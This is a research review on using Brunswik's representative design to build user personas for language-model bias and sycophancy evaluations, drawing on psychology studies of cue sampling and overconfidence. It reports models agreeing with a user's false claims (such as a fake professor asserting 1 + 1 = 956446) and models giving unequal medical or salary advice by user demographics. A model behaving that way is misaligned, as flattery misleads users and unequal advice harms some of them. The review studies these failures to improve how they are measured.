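# Representative design for user personas in behavioral evaluations of language models

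## What is a user persona in an evaluation, and how is it usually built?

In language model testing, a user persona is a description or set of signals indicating who the user is. Researchers write personas to find out whether a chatbot treats people differently, for example by suggesting a lower salary to a woman than to a man with the same job offer, or by giving a teenager less medical information than an adult. User-conditioned behavior is the part of a model's behavior that changes with stated or inferred information about the user. The usual way to measure it takes little effort. A researcher takes a question, adds a sentence about the person asking, and compares the answers.

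Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used health questions in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. In one example, a user writes "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" and then asks, "Should I go to the doctor?" The basic version contains only this message and an instruction to answer yes or no. Another version begins with a line labelled "MEMORY" that reads "User is a Black male". A third begins with an earlier conversation about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric drive, from a user whom the source dataset records as a Black man, and the weight-loss question follows as his next message. The symptoms are the same in each version, and the correct answer is too, because the researchers used only cases in which race and gender have no bearing on whether someone should see a doctor.

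The "MEMORY" line is an attribute template, a fixed sentence with a slot for one or a few user attributes, which the researcher adds to an otherwise unchanged prompt. Replacing "Black" with "White" creates the comparison prompt. The Escalade conversation has no such slot, so the model can infer things about the user only from the topic and the wording. Both are cues, the general term for any signal from which a model could infer an attribute. First names and dialects are also cues.

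### What the model receives

The prompt is all the text a model gets before it answers. In a commercial chatbot, the user writes only some of it, because the company usually puts a system prompt first. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, its Claude apps start every conversation with one that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviors. Updates to that text do not apply to the API, which programmers use to call the model directly. Researchers mostly work through the API. For example, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran their baseline test of smoking-cessation advice on six models with no system prompt, so they tested a slightly different product from the app a smoker would use on a phone.

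The next part is the conversation history, which contains the earlier turns between user and model. Stored memory carries information across separate conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches these sources only when that context seems likely to help.

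The form of this memory has changed quickly. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 product announcement, describes the first version, from April 2024, as a list of notes that depended on strong hints, such as an explicit request to remember something. A year later, a background process began to draw on the chat history as well, and the 2026 version keeps an up-to-date summary of many conversations. In the company's examples, the system's memory includes one user's camera, underwater housing and flash units, and a traveler's need for strong air conditioning and dislike of cramped seating. A one-line persona giving race and sex looks like an entry on the 2024 list, and not much like what a regular user now brings to a conversation.

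The literature often confuses two meanings of "persona." A user persona describes whoever is asking the model a question, as in the weight-loss example. But "persona" can also mean a role that the model itself must play. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), for example, used system prompts to give 13 models 275 different characters and then counted how often each character agreed with the user's opinions. A finding about one kind of persona may not hold for the other.

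### What the evaluations look for

Many of these tests check for unequal advice. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) put real conversations between people and chatbots before questions whose answers should not depend on the user's identity. A doctor checked the medical questions. Both models tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor for the same symptoms. Differences in suggested salary were also statistically significant but small, at most a little over $400.

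Other tests look for the opposite failure, in which a model treats all users the same when it should adapt to them. For example, if a user has mentioned being vegetarian, OpenAI wants later meal suggestions to fit, and it can test whether they do.

Some cases fall in between and are harder to judge, including one from the smoking study. Yousefi and colleagues asked each model four questions in the voice of twelve personas, including a 16-year-old who had moved from vaping to cigarettes and a 68-year-old retired pharmacist. They collected 2,880 answers, half of them with an added system prompt meant to make the facts consistent across personas. Without that prompt, GPT-5.5 named prescription medications in 22% of its answers to teenagers and in 88% of its answers to the 40-year-olds and the retired. This difference is partly good practice, since the US Food and Drug Administration has not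 approved these drugs for adolescents who want to quit. But the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues the relevant guidance, says only that the evidence for this age group is insufficient, which is weaker than advising against the drugs. Evaluators can't tell from the percentages alone whether the model is biased, so they have to decide beforehand what a 16-year-old should be told.

Another result is harder to defend on clinical grounds. Five of the six models gave fewer of seven basic facts to personas who claimed expertise than to personas who claimed none. Here too, the researchers don't attribute the difference to the claim of expertise, because their expert personas also differ from their novices in occupation and smoking history. They call their choice of ages "purposive rather than representative", a description that would also fit much of the field.

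Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong. Testing for it requires a user with an opinion, and researchers can either invent this user or use a real person. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used real people. Models explained ten political topics with and without each participant's own conversation history, and the participants judged how closely each explanation matched their views.

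The safety of advice for vulnerable users can depend on facts that a demographic persona leaves out. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated advice from real conversations in four countries of the Global South, first on the text alone and then with the user's profile in view. In one conversation, the model recommended heavy compound exercises to a user in India who wanted muscle tone. Judged on the text alone, the advice carried a minor risk of strain and scored 6 for safety. The score dropped to 1 when the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine, because the exercises could then cause a hernia or internal tearing. The model's answer was the same in both ratings, so the drop measures how well the answer suits the user, not how the model changes its answer for different users. A persona template with fields only for age, sex and race would omit the surgery.

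### Two early templates

Sycophancy researchers were using fill-in biographies by 2022, when Perez and colleagues published tests in which users introduce themselves before asking for an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) reran those tests on Google's PaLM models and added a test with 2,500 false sums. When the prompt included no user opinion, every model but the smallest almost always rejected the sums. When the prompt introduced the user as John Doe, a professor of mathematics who agreed with a false sum such as 1 + 1 = 956446, the models tended to switch and agree with him.

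The test exposed this striking failure without a realistic user, but it can't show how much the professorship contributed, because the title and the wrong opinion always appear together. Wei and colleagues also wrote a template for training data meant to fix the problem. It drew a random name, an age from 30 to 90 and a university from a list of ten famous ones, and it made every user a professor with a doctorate in linguistics. This is an absurd picture of the people who use chatbots, but it probably did little harm, because the purpose was to teach a model that a claim does not become true because someone endorses it.

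The other early example, from research on discrimination, is *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The team used a language model to help write 70 scenarios in which somebody must make a decision about a person. They then filled in that person's details with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, for a total of 9,450 questions. They invented the cases because studies on real people raise privacy and ethical problems, and because they wanted to anticipate uses of language models that did not exist yet.

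These attributes describe the person under discussion, not the user, so strictly speaking they are not user personas. But the same slots fit easily into the user's own message. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), one set of prompts opens with "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and another replaces "Black" with "White". The request comes after this introduction, which a real user seems unlikely to write.

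### What 63 studies did

In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) give the best available count for judging how typical these examples are. They searched the proceedings of leading conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction, from January 2023 to April 2025, for papers with the word "persona" in the title or abstract. Two of them independently screened every paper, and a third reviewer settled disputes. They kept the 63 full papers that ran experiments on at least one pretrained model and sorted the personas into five types.

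| Type of persona | Example or usual source | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| "I am" statements | "I am a woman. I have 2 kids." | The user |
| "You are" statements | "You are a person from New York City" | The model, in a role |
| Preferences | "I love to go to Disney World" | Usually the user |
| Real conversations | Chat data, mostly modified versions of the PersonaChat dataset | A speaker in the chat |
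| Survey responses | "Age: 73", "Openness: Extremely High" | A survey respondent |

Studies that use real conversations may be less realistic than they seem. Batzner and colleagues say such conversations appear the most realistic, but note that most of these studies rely on reworked PersonaChat data. In PersonaChat, paid crowd workers talked to each other while playing short profiles they had been assigned, so the data doesn't show people writing as themselves or asking a chatbot for help.

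Of the 63 papers, 27 (43%) aimed at an undifferentiated "general population". Only 22 (35%) discussed in their main text whether their personas were representative of anyone. In 38 papers (60%) the whole setting was artificial, and the reviewers doubted that users would ever interact with a model that way. Gender was the most common attribute (25 papers), ahead of age (19), race or ethnicity (17), political views (16), education (14) and religion (12). Disability and economic status appeared in five papers each. About half the papers named no sociodemographic attribute in the main text.

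A study can reasonably make claims about the general population, and it could sample that population properly, as pollsters try to do. The problem is that most papers making claims about the general population don't say how their personas relate to it.

The percentages do not apply directly to user personas, though, because many of the 63 papers have the model play a role, and the review does not report the two kinds separately. The search would also have missed bias studies that mention names or dialects but never use the word "persona", and the review did not count discussions of representativeness in appendices. So the 35% describes persona research in general, and the share for bias audits like the weight-loss one could be higher or lower.

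### Two ways to design the test

In a systematic design, the researcher varies chosen factors while holding the others constant, or crosses the chosen factors in all combinations. The 9,450 decision questions are a clear example. The advantage is that when two prompts differ in a single word, any reliable difference between the answers must come from that word.

In a representative design, an idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, researchers sample cases from the situations to which the results will apply, or build cases that preserve the properties of those situations. They therefore need to define a reference class, meaning a population of users and their conversations, before writing any prompts.

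Most persona tests are systematic, but people want to use them to draw conclusions about real users. A bare attribute template might exaggerate unequal treatment, because it makes race or sex prominent in a conversation where neither would normally come up. It might also hide unequal treatment, if models respond mainly to things the template leaves out, such as a user's way of speaking or medical history. The question is whether bare templates mismeasure how models treat real users and, if so, in which direction and for which kinds of evaluation.

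## What is representative design, and what problem does it address?

Representative design began as Egon Brunswik's criticism of laboratory research on perception. Brunswik trained in Vienna in the 1920s and later taught psychology at Berkeley. He died in 1955, and his last book came out the following year.

*Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) gives the example of a standard laboratory task that military examiners used to test recruits' depth perception in the Second World War. Recruits adjusted two or three rods until the rods looked equally far away. The apparatus removed nearly every sign of depth except the slight difference between the two eyes' views. Scores on the task had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth when landing a plane. Brunswik thought this was to be expected, because the information available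 in the two situations had almost nothing in common.

### Tied and untied variables

Experimental psychologists of the time had borrowed systematic design from physics, usually in its simplest form, which changes one variable at a time. Brunswik argued that systematic design often fails to isolate what the experimenter wants to study.

The Galton bar, a classic piece of laboratory equipment, illustrates the problem. An observer compares the lengths of the two halves of a horizontal bar. Both halves are the same distance from the eye, so the physically longer half always casts the longer image on the retina, and the correlation between physical length and image length is exactly 1. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two quantities show no tendency to rise and fall together.) An observer who gets every comparison right may be judging the object or only its image, and the experimenter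 can't find out which by running more trials. Brunswik called such variables artificially "tied". In ordinary life, the larger object often casts the smaller image. A distant bus, for example, can cast a smaller image than a nearby bicycle, but people still judge the bus to be larger.

Factorial experiments separate tied variables by testing every combination of their values. Brunswik discussed one in which rats pulled strings. It had five variables, including the length of the string and the time since the rat's last meal, each with three levels. This made 243 combinations (3⁵), with one rat for each. Brunswik thought this was progress, since several things could now vary at once. But every combination was equally common, so the correlations among the five variables were all 0, and he thought correlations of exactly 0 or 1 were rare in nature. He called these variables artificially "untied".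 Testing every combination can also include some that could never occur in nature.

Holding something constant has a similar effect. In Brunswik's own research on judging personality from photographs, the soldiers in the pictures wore identical clothing and took the same posture. This kept clothes from influencing the judges, but it also removed any connection between how people dress and what they are like.

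In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig recount a further complaint that even a large factorial experiment separates only the variables its designers thought to cross. Each of those variables stays tied to an indefinite number of others.

### The lens model

Brunswik cared about natural correlations because of his theory of perception and judgment, which he drew as a lens. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, explain it with the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail or keep them in custody.

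The judge needs to know whether the defendant will abscond, which nobody can observe in advance. Brunswik called the thing to be judged the distal variable. The judge can observe cues, such as the defendant's age, alleged offense and ties to the community. In the diagram, lines fan out from the distal variable to the cues and then converge on the judge's decision, as light does through a convex lens.

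Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with absconding across many cases. Community ties might predict absconding better than the seriousness of the charge. But some defendants with a permanent home will abscond and some without one will turn up for trial, so even the best combination of cues may leave the judge uncertain.

The cues also correlate with each other. For instance, men are more likely than women to face charges of sexual offenses, so the defendant's sex and the type of charge carry overlapping information. This overlap lets a judge substitute one cue for another. If the file contains nothing about community ties, a judge who believes age and community ties go together can use age instead. Brunswik called this "vicarious functioning" and regarded it as the basis of all successful adaptation to an uncertain world.

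A researcher can then correlate the judge's decisions with what the defendants later did, over a series of cases. This correlation measures the judge's achievement. The correlation between each cue and the decisions measures the weight that the judge puts on that cue. According to Brunswik, a well-adjusted organism should rank the cues in the same order by weight as by validity. But he allowed that people could give a cue more weight than it deserves, and suspected that they do so in many social stereotypes.

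An experimenter might write bail files by crossing all the cues, so that age is unrelated to community ties and sex is unrelated to the charge. A judge whose habits suit real files may do worse on these, or may start judging differently. Either way, the experimenter learns less than expected about how judges decide in court.

The lens model also applies to a chatbot and its user. The user's age could be the distal variable, and vocabulary, topic and a mention of homework could be the cues. The chatbot's answer corresponds to the bail decision.

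Brunswik called cue validity "ecological validity", but most researchers today use that phrase to mean that an experiment resembles real life. In Brunswik's sense, community ties can be a highly valid cue to absconding even if a judge reads about them in a crude questionnaire, and a perfect replica of a courtroom can be full of cues that predict nothing. Kenneth Hammond, who had been Brunswik's student, called the newer usage a corruption in *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998). He found the history ironic because people who demand "ecological validity" in the modern sense are usually asking for something close to representative design, which most psychologists had rejected. The confusion has persisted, and *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, a commentary on a 2019 article, aims to restore Brunswik's definitions of both terms.

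### Sampling people but not situations

Psychologists of Brunswik's time knew not to generalize about people from one or two subjects, but they were much less careful about generalizing across situations. Brunswik collected examples from research on whether people can judge intelligence from appearance. One study had 274 judges and photographs of 12 children. Another had 323 judges and films of 15 students. In the most extreme case, a psychologist took a newspaper report as evidence that nobody can judge intelligence by looking. The report described a crowd that had seen two faces and failed to tell a railroad president from a "feeble-minded criminal".

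More judges would have made the answer about those two men more exact but given no more information about anyone else. Hammond called this a "double standard" and cited the rule from ordinary sampling theory that researchers may generalize only to the kinds of people and circumstances they have sampled. Several times a year, he still saw journals publish studies in which judges assessed only one person. The contrast is less sharp in practice because, as Dhami and colleagues point out, psychologists rarely draw their participants at random either and mostly rely on students.

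In a persona evaluation, the model corresponds to the judge and the prompts correspond to the faces. Running a template on more models, or more times on each model, is like recruiting more judges. The thousands of answers in the smoking-cessation study came from only twelve personas, so they provide much less evidence about other smokers than one might expect from the total.

Brunswik showed in a 1944 study that researchers could sample situations. For four weeks, a recorder followed a graduate student around Berkeley, stopped her at irregular moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The recorder then measured the object and its distance from her. Dhami and colleagues report 180 situations, but Brunswik's book reports 174. He analyzed the 93 of these in which the length she was judging lay at right angles to her line of sight.

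Her estimates had a correlation of about .99 with the true sizes, which slightly overstates her accuracy. The largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and over such a range, as Brunswik acknowledged, even an error of three or four times the true size hardly lowers the correlation. The correlation between the objects' physical size and the size of their retinal images matters more. It was .70 across the 93 situations, and only .14 without the objects smaller than ten centimeters. (Brunswik calculated these on a logarithmic scale.) This correlation would have been 1 with the Galton bar and 0 in a factorial design.

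Brunswik also used the data to check some older laboratory findings. The data supported the rule that errors in judging length grow in proportion to the length. They did not show the well-known tendency to overestimate vertical lines, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only 25 vertical lengths. He argued that such sampling lets researchers notice the occasional serious failure of perception while giving full credit to the successes (passage reproduced in Brunswik Society, 2022).

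The study had only one participant, which seems to reverse the double standard. The recorder made separate estimates and did about as well, but two people are still a small basis for conclusions about human vision. The study does support conclusions about how one student judged size across her ordinary surroundings, while the two-face experiment could not support conclusions that broad about anyone.

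### How to make a design representative

Brunswik preferred to sample randomly from the reference class, which has become easier since 1944. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, describes using mobile phones to ask students and business executives about their decisions at random moments, up to four times a day for up to two weeks. He collected about 1,200 decisions from 34 participants.

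If researchers cannot sample situations at random, they can try to cover the range of situations another way, such as by filling a quota for each type. Brunswik called this "canvassing" and considered it a primitive form of coverage. They could also study every situation in the population, which is ideal in theory but rarely feasible.

Hybrid designs combine systematic and representative features. In the 1930s, Brunswik and a colleague, L. Reiter, made drawings of faces with three forehead heights, three mouth heights and three distances between the eyes. They also varied two features of the nose, leaving out two of the nine combinations because they were unrealistic. This gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 faces, which ten adults ranked for qualities such as mood, age and intelligence. A high mouth made a face look young and cheerful, and a low mouth made it look old and sad.

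Brunswik refused to call the 189 drawings a sample because they did not come from any population of faces. He also warned that a small change, such as adding hair, might alter the results considerably. The same criticism applies to the 9,450 decision questions used to test language models for discrimination. There are many of them, but nobody drew them from a population of real decisions.

Hammond later distinguished two ways to make a design representative. Researchers can take real cases, as Brunswik did, which Hammond called substantive situational sampling. They can also build cases with the right formal properties: the number of cues, their values, how common each value is, how the cues correlate with each other, and how well each cue predicts the outcome. Hammond called this formal situational sampling, and it allowed researchers to return to the laboratory.

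Dhami and colleagues illustrate the formal approach with a study of highway safety that Hammond and others published in 1987. Twenty-one highway engineers judged the safety of 40 highways. The true answer for each was its accident rate per mile traveled, averaged over seven years. Safety experts had identified ten cues that mattered, such as lane width. The researchers took eight from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes. The engineers then saw the information as filmstrips, as bar graphs or in formulas. The bar graphs didn't look like roads, but they preserved the correlations between lane width and the other cues on real highways.

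Researchers who build cases this way need to know a lot about the real ones. They may have to interview people who do the task, watch them at work or go through old records. The hardest part is preserving the correlations between cues, and Hoffrage and Hertwig found that even committed followers of Brunswik rarely did so when they constructed their cases.

### Objections and replies

Full representative design takes a lot of work. Brunswik himself called it a "formidable task" and said that the 1944 study had taken an almost inordinate amount of time. Decades later, Hammond replied that recordings and simulations were removing this obstacle, since a researcher could, for example, replay a weather forecaster's radar images. With language models, running even thousands of test conversations takes little time or money, but obtaining conversations like those of real users is harder.

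Loss of control is a more serious difficulty. If cues vary as they do in life, they vary together, and it may be impossible to tell which one changed the response. Brunswik wanted to separate them afterwards through partial correlation, which estimates how closely two variables are related once the influence of a third has been removed. This worked well in 1944, when the correlation between true and estimated size was still .98 after he removed the influence of retinal size. But he knew from the laws of optics exactly what to measure, and nobody has comparable knowledge about chatbot users. If older users ask about different illnesses and write longer messages, for example, a statistical correction can deal with these differences only if someone has recorded them. Dhami and colleagues note that the available techniques also have problems of their own. Systematic design has an advantage here,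 and a hybrid can keep part of it, for instance by taking a real conversation and changing one cue.

Researchers must also decide what the sample should represent. Hoffrage and Hertwig studied this with the simple task of deciding which of two cities has more inhabitants. One possible cue is whether a city has an intercity railway station. Among the 65 German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants, this cue pointed to the larger city in 77% of the pairs in which only one city had a station. Among the 16 cities with over 300,000, the figure was 0%. For eleven other cues, the equivalent figure changed by about ten percentage points on average between the two groups of cities.

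The choice also changed a conclusion about people. Austrian students compared pairs of American cities and rated their confidence in each answer. When the researchers drew cities at random from those with more than 200,000 inhabitants, the students' average confidence was 70.7% and they got 72.3% right, so they judged their own knowledge well. With cities of more than 400,000, confidence rose to 73.6% while accuracy fell to 61.5%, so the students looked clearly overconfident. Each of these groups had only ten students, but the same pattern appeared in other groups, for whom the researchers controlled how the cities were paired. Both sets of cities were random samples, each representative of a different population.

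Hoffrage and Hertwig say they have no general solution, because any sample that is representative of one class will be biased with respect to some larger or smaller one. They suggest practical ways around the problem. Researchers can pick a small class and include all of it, such as every country in Africa. They can find out how often people meet each kind of case. Or they can take the cases from the participant's daily life, as Brunswik did. For chatbots, an evaluator has to choose among many reasonable reference classes, such as "all users", "users with a medical question" and "teenagers who want to quit smoking". A model could treat women and men alike in one of these classes and differently in another.

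In 1955, the psychologist Ernest Hilgard commented on Brunswik's ideas and called representative designs "no more foolproof" than systematic ones. Dhami and colleagues thought Brunswik's reply was inadequate, and Brunswik died that July without developing it. Hilgard was right in the sense that a careful sample from the wrong population will mislead people, just as a bad template will. But a researcher who names a population gives critics something to check. Without a named population, as Brunswik put it, nobody can tell whether an experiment is typical or "more like a bearded lady at the fringes of reality".

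Some experimenters reject the demand altogether. The best-known defense of artificial experiments is the psychologist Douglas Mook's 1983 paper *In Defense of External Invalidity*. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which it was obtained. Mook argued that an artificial setting may be perfectly suitable for testing a theory's prediction or finding out whether something can happen at all, and that many experimenters are doing this rather than estimating what happens in everyday life. Hammond had often heard a similar argument from colleagues. He thought the two sides had reached an impasse, and asked only that authors make clear which side they were on.

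Brunswik had already conceded much of this. He wrote that a couple in which the wife is taller than her husband proves that wives can be taller, but not that they usually are. A systematic experiment can likewise show that something is possible, which is often all a researcher needs. He thought such experiments were weakest at estimating how much each of several competing factors contributes. Hogarth's explanation is that a factorial experiment measures the effect of one variable while the others are held fixed. Those other variables change outside the laboratory, so the size of the effect may be different there.

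This concession applies to persona tests. The test with false sums only had to show that something was possible, so an invented professor was enough. The claim that a chatbot sends older users to the doctor ten percentage points less often than younger ones is about quantity, so the mix of cases matters.

Hogarth thinks the principles of representative design are worth following because they give researchers a clear basis for deciding how far a result extends. He thinks researchers can usually find suitable participants, but that suitable situations are much harder to obtain. They usually cannot sample situations at random, so they must use their judgment to fill something like quotas. They should also check whether their results change when they select different situations. As a caution, he cites early research on memory, in which people learned lists of nonsense syllables such as DAX and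 ZUC. The experiments accurately measured the limits of this kind of memory, but people remember a story through its context and meaning, and he thinks the method misled psychologists for years.

### Does the argument apply to a trained model?

Hammond's version of the argument for representative design relies only on sampling, not on a theory of the mind. If a system, whether a language model, a judge or a rat, responds differently to different inputs, its average response to unusual inputs may differ from its average response to common ones.

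Brunswik also made a stronger claim, which does depend on adaptation. He believed that organisms come to rely on cues in a world where those cues are correlated in certain ways, and that an experimenter who removes the correlations may disrupt the process under study. Adaptation is also why he expected people to give the most weight to the most valid cues.

A trained model meets this condition only in part. Learning to predict text makes a language model reflect which names, topics and phrases occur together in that text, so it can substitute one cue for another, as the bail judge does. But it has adapted to a collection of text, and to examples and ratings that its developer added later, and these may represent its current users poorly. A cue's validity could therefore differ between the training data and the users, as the railway station's did between the two sets of German cities. Training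 also rewards a correct guess about a user's age or race only indirectly, when the guess improves the model's predictions or ratings.

We therefore can't assume that a model weighs cues by how well they predict the truth about its users. We also can't yet assume that a bare line such as "User is a Black male" triggers an abnormal process just because real users rarely write that way. Experiments like the one with the weight-loss question can test this.

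## Does representative sampling change findings about people?

To test Brunswik's argument, researchers need to study the same judgment with representative and unrepresentative cases and compare the results. Few have done this, partly because even his followers rarely constructed representative cases.

Dhami and colleagues searched databases up to July 1999 and found 143 studies of how people weigh cues. In a typical study, each person judges a few dozen cases, and the researcher uses regression to estimate how much weight the person puts on each cue. Researchers call this pattern of weights a judgment policy. In 74 of the studies, the researchers cited Brunswik or later work in his tradition. The other 69 served as a comparison.

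The Brunswikians used real cases in 43% of their studies, compared with 19% of studies outside the tradition. These studies typically had about twice as many cases as participants, so they avoided the double standard that Brunswik had complained about. But 42 of the Brunswikian studies used constructed cases, and 33 of these (79%) crossed the cues in a factorial design, almost the same share as outside the tradition (77%). None of the 33 screened out unrealistic combinations, although doing so would have taken little effort. The researchers described the cases as realistic in 23 of the 42 studies, but only three combined the cues representatively.

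Dhami and colleagues suggest that one reason is the work involved and the other is that each cue's separate effect is easier to estimate when the cues are uncorrelated. Some methodological guides by Brunswik's own followers therefore advised researchers to reduce or remove the correlations.

### Judging pigs, cars and defendants

The review found nine studies that compared judgment policies under the two kinds of design. Two of them did so rigorously, testing the same people under both.

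In one study, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of 64 pigs described on paper, which combined 11 characteristics in a partly factorial design. Two months later, they rated eight pigs in photographs. Between 9 and 11 characteristics had a statistically significant effect on each expert's ratings of the paper pigs, but fewer than three did with the photographs. Experts may need only a few cues when the cues are correlated as they are on real animals. But the photographs could have produced fewer significant effects even if the experts judged in the same way both times, because eight photographs are too few to estimate 11 separate weights, and a regression may attribute the effect of two correlated characteristics to only one of them.

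In the other, 62 business students rated how likely they were to buy each of 18 hypothetical cars whose features were uncorrelated. They also rated a version of the same cars in which the features went together more plausibly. The students weighted two of the five features differently in the two versions, and two further studies replicated this. Yet the two sets of weights predicted the students' ratings of other cars equally well.

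The remaining seven comparisons were less rigorous:

| Judgment | Constructed cases | Real or more representative cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment in a country | 8 students, 75 cases crossing two cues | 8 other students, 75 cases like those in their training | Five students had nonlinear policies with crossed cues, none with familiar cases |
| Amount of bail | 18 judges, 8 cases each | 105 decisions by 5 of the judges | Three significant cues on paper, one in court |
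| Prison or probation | 72 cases given to judges | 800 court cases | Different weights, and more cues used on paper |
| Whether to drive across a junction | 20 students, 20 cases | 2,350 observations of drivers turning left | Some agreement, but different weights |
| Pay disputes | 19 arbitrators, 32 police disputes | The same arbitrators' decisions in 208 teacher disputes | Same order of importance for the cues |
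| Patients' mental health | 28 family doctors, 50 cases | 90 videotaped consultations | No significant difference in weights |
| Appearance of shopping centers | 16 cases per person | 29 existing centers | Same cue most important, but 4 significant cues against 10 |

These results don't settle whether representative sampling changes findings, because the two conditions usually differed in more than the sampling of cases. Judges in an experiment read a summary instead of seeing and hearing the defendant as they would in court. The driving study compared students' answers with the behavior of strangers. Researchers also tended to use one statistical method for the constructed cases and another for the real ones, and the number of significant cues depends on the number of cases. The direction of the difference varied too, with constructed cases producing more significant cues than real ones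 in the studies of pigs and bail but fewer in the study of shopping centers.

### Overconfidence in quizzes

Research on confidence provides stronger evidence because researchers could change how they chose the questions while keeping the task the same. In the standard task, people answer questions like the Austrian students' comparisons of American cities and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Overconfidence is people's average confidence minus the percentage they get right. In earlier studies, only 80% of the answers people called certain were correct, and psychologists regarded this as a stable flaw in human reasoning.

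Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that the flaw was often in the choice of questions. In their theory, a person who can't recall the answer looks for a cue, chooses the answer it points to, and reports the cue's validity as their confidence.

Another cue for choosing the larger of two German cities, besides a railway station, is whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. Among West German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants, the city with a team was larger in 91% of the pairs where only one had a team. Someone who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and feel about 91% confident. In 100 such pairs drawn at random, they will get about 91 right, so their confidence is accurate.

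Now suppose a quiz writer keeps the nine surprising pairs but only nine of the others, because the rest seem too obvious. The same person reasons as before and is still 91% confident, but gets only 9 out of 18 right, and so looks overconfident by 41 points. Real quiz writers are presumably less extreme, but they do like surprising questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Rome is, but almost everyone gets this wrong, so it is a more likely quiz question than one about Berlin and Rome.

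To test the theory, they randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students about all 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zipper was invented before or after 1920. On the general-knowledge questions, their confidence averaged 66.7% and they got 52.9% right, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the random city pairs, their confidence averaged 70.8% and they got 71.7% right, so they were underconfident by 0.9 points. Warning students about overconfidence did not reduce it, and neither did offering a prize. In a second experiment, with 97 new students, overconfidence was 15.4 points on the general-knowledge questions and 2.8 on random city pairs.

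Random sampling made the students look worse at estimating how many questions they had got right, which they did after each block of 50. They were off by about one on the general-knowledge questions, but underestimated their score by about nine on the random pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to people basing the estimate on their experience of quizzes, which usually contain more misleading questions than a random sample does.

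### Were the random questions just easier?

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random questions were easier. People tend to be more overconfident on harder questions (the hard–easy effect), so the difference in difficulty alone might explain the results. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence on hard questions about American states, such as which of two states had the higher voting rate.

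Gigerenzer and colleagues had already picked out 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and found that overconfidence returned. This shows that the topic didn't cause its earlier disappearance, but it doesn't answer the objection about difficulty, because choosing pairs that many students got wrong also selects for pairs with misleading cues.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected 130 sets of results, 35 from studies that drew questions at random from a defined population and 95 from studies that did not. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, as the theory predicts if people rely on the same cues. Accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the others, so overconfidence was about 1 point and 9 points, respectively. When they compared hard sets with the same accuracy, averaging 65%,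 overconfidence was 5 points on the random questions and 10 on the others. Difficulty therefore explains some, but not all, of the original gap.

The remaining 5 points on hard random questions might be a real bias, but they might also be a statistical artifact. Juslin and colleagues describe three ways in which a hard–easy effect can arise without any bias in reasoning:

- The confidence scale starts at 50%, so people who get half the answers right can't look underconfident. People who get everything right can't look overconfident.
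- Accuracy enters the calculation twice. Suppose someone's confidence and true accuracy are both 75%, but an unlucky set of questions brings their score down to 70%. The set then looks harder, and the person looks five points overconfident.
- Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated. When accuracy on a set is unusually low, confidence will therefore tend to be less extreme, which also looks like overconfidence.

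They corrected 17 of their own random sets for the first two problems. Before the correction, overconfidence rose by about 6 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by 2, which was not statistically significant. They caution that errors may accumulate when corrections are combined. However, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, had corrected for the second problem by measuring difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other. According to Juslin and colleagues, this left no significant hard–easy effect across eight topics. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, later derived the conditions under which the effect appears and concluded that all types of judges almost always show it. If so, finding the effect does little to support any particular explanation of it.

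Researchers still disagreed about whether any real overconfidence remained. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, concluded that some did, even with representative questions. Responding to similar claims, Juslin and colleagues said they could not find a single study with random questions, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. But overconfidence could be hard to detect in such studies, because the artifacts that exaggerate it on hard questions can hide it on easy ones. About half of the random question sets also came from their own laboratory. It seems safe to conclude that the choice of questions caused much of the overconfidence in these quizzes, but not that people have no such bias.

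The result also applies only to two-choice questions about facts. Juslin and colleagues acknowledge that people are more overconfident when they have to give a range, such as the lowest and highest plausible population of a city. Moore and Healy (2008), in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, criticize researchers, including Juslin and colleagues, for assuming that different types of overconfidence have the same cause.

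The choice of questions may have misled theorists as well. One popular explanation for overconfidence was that people search their memory for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen. Sieck (2007) notes that direct evidence for this was scarce, perhaps partly because psychologists had treated overconfidence itself as evidence.

### Hindsight bias

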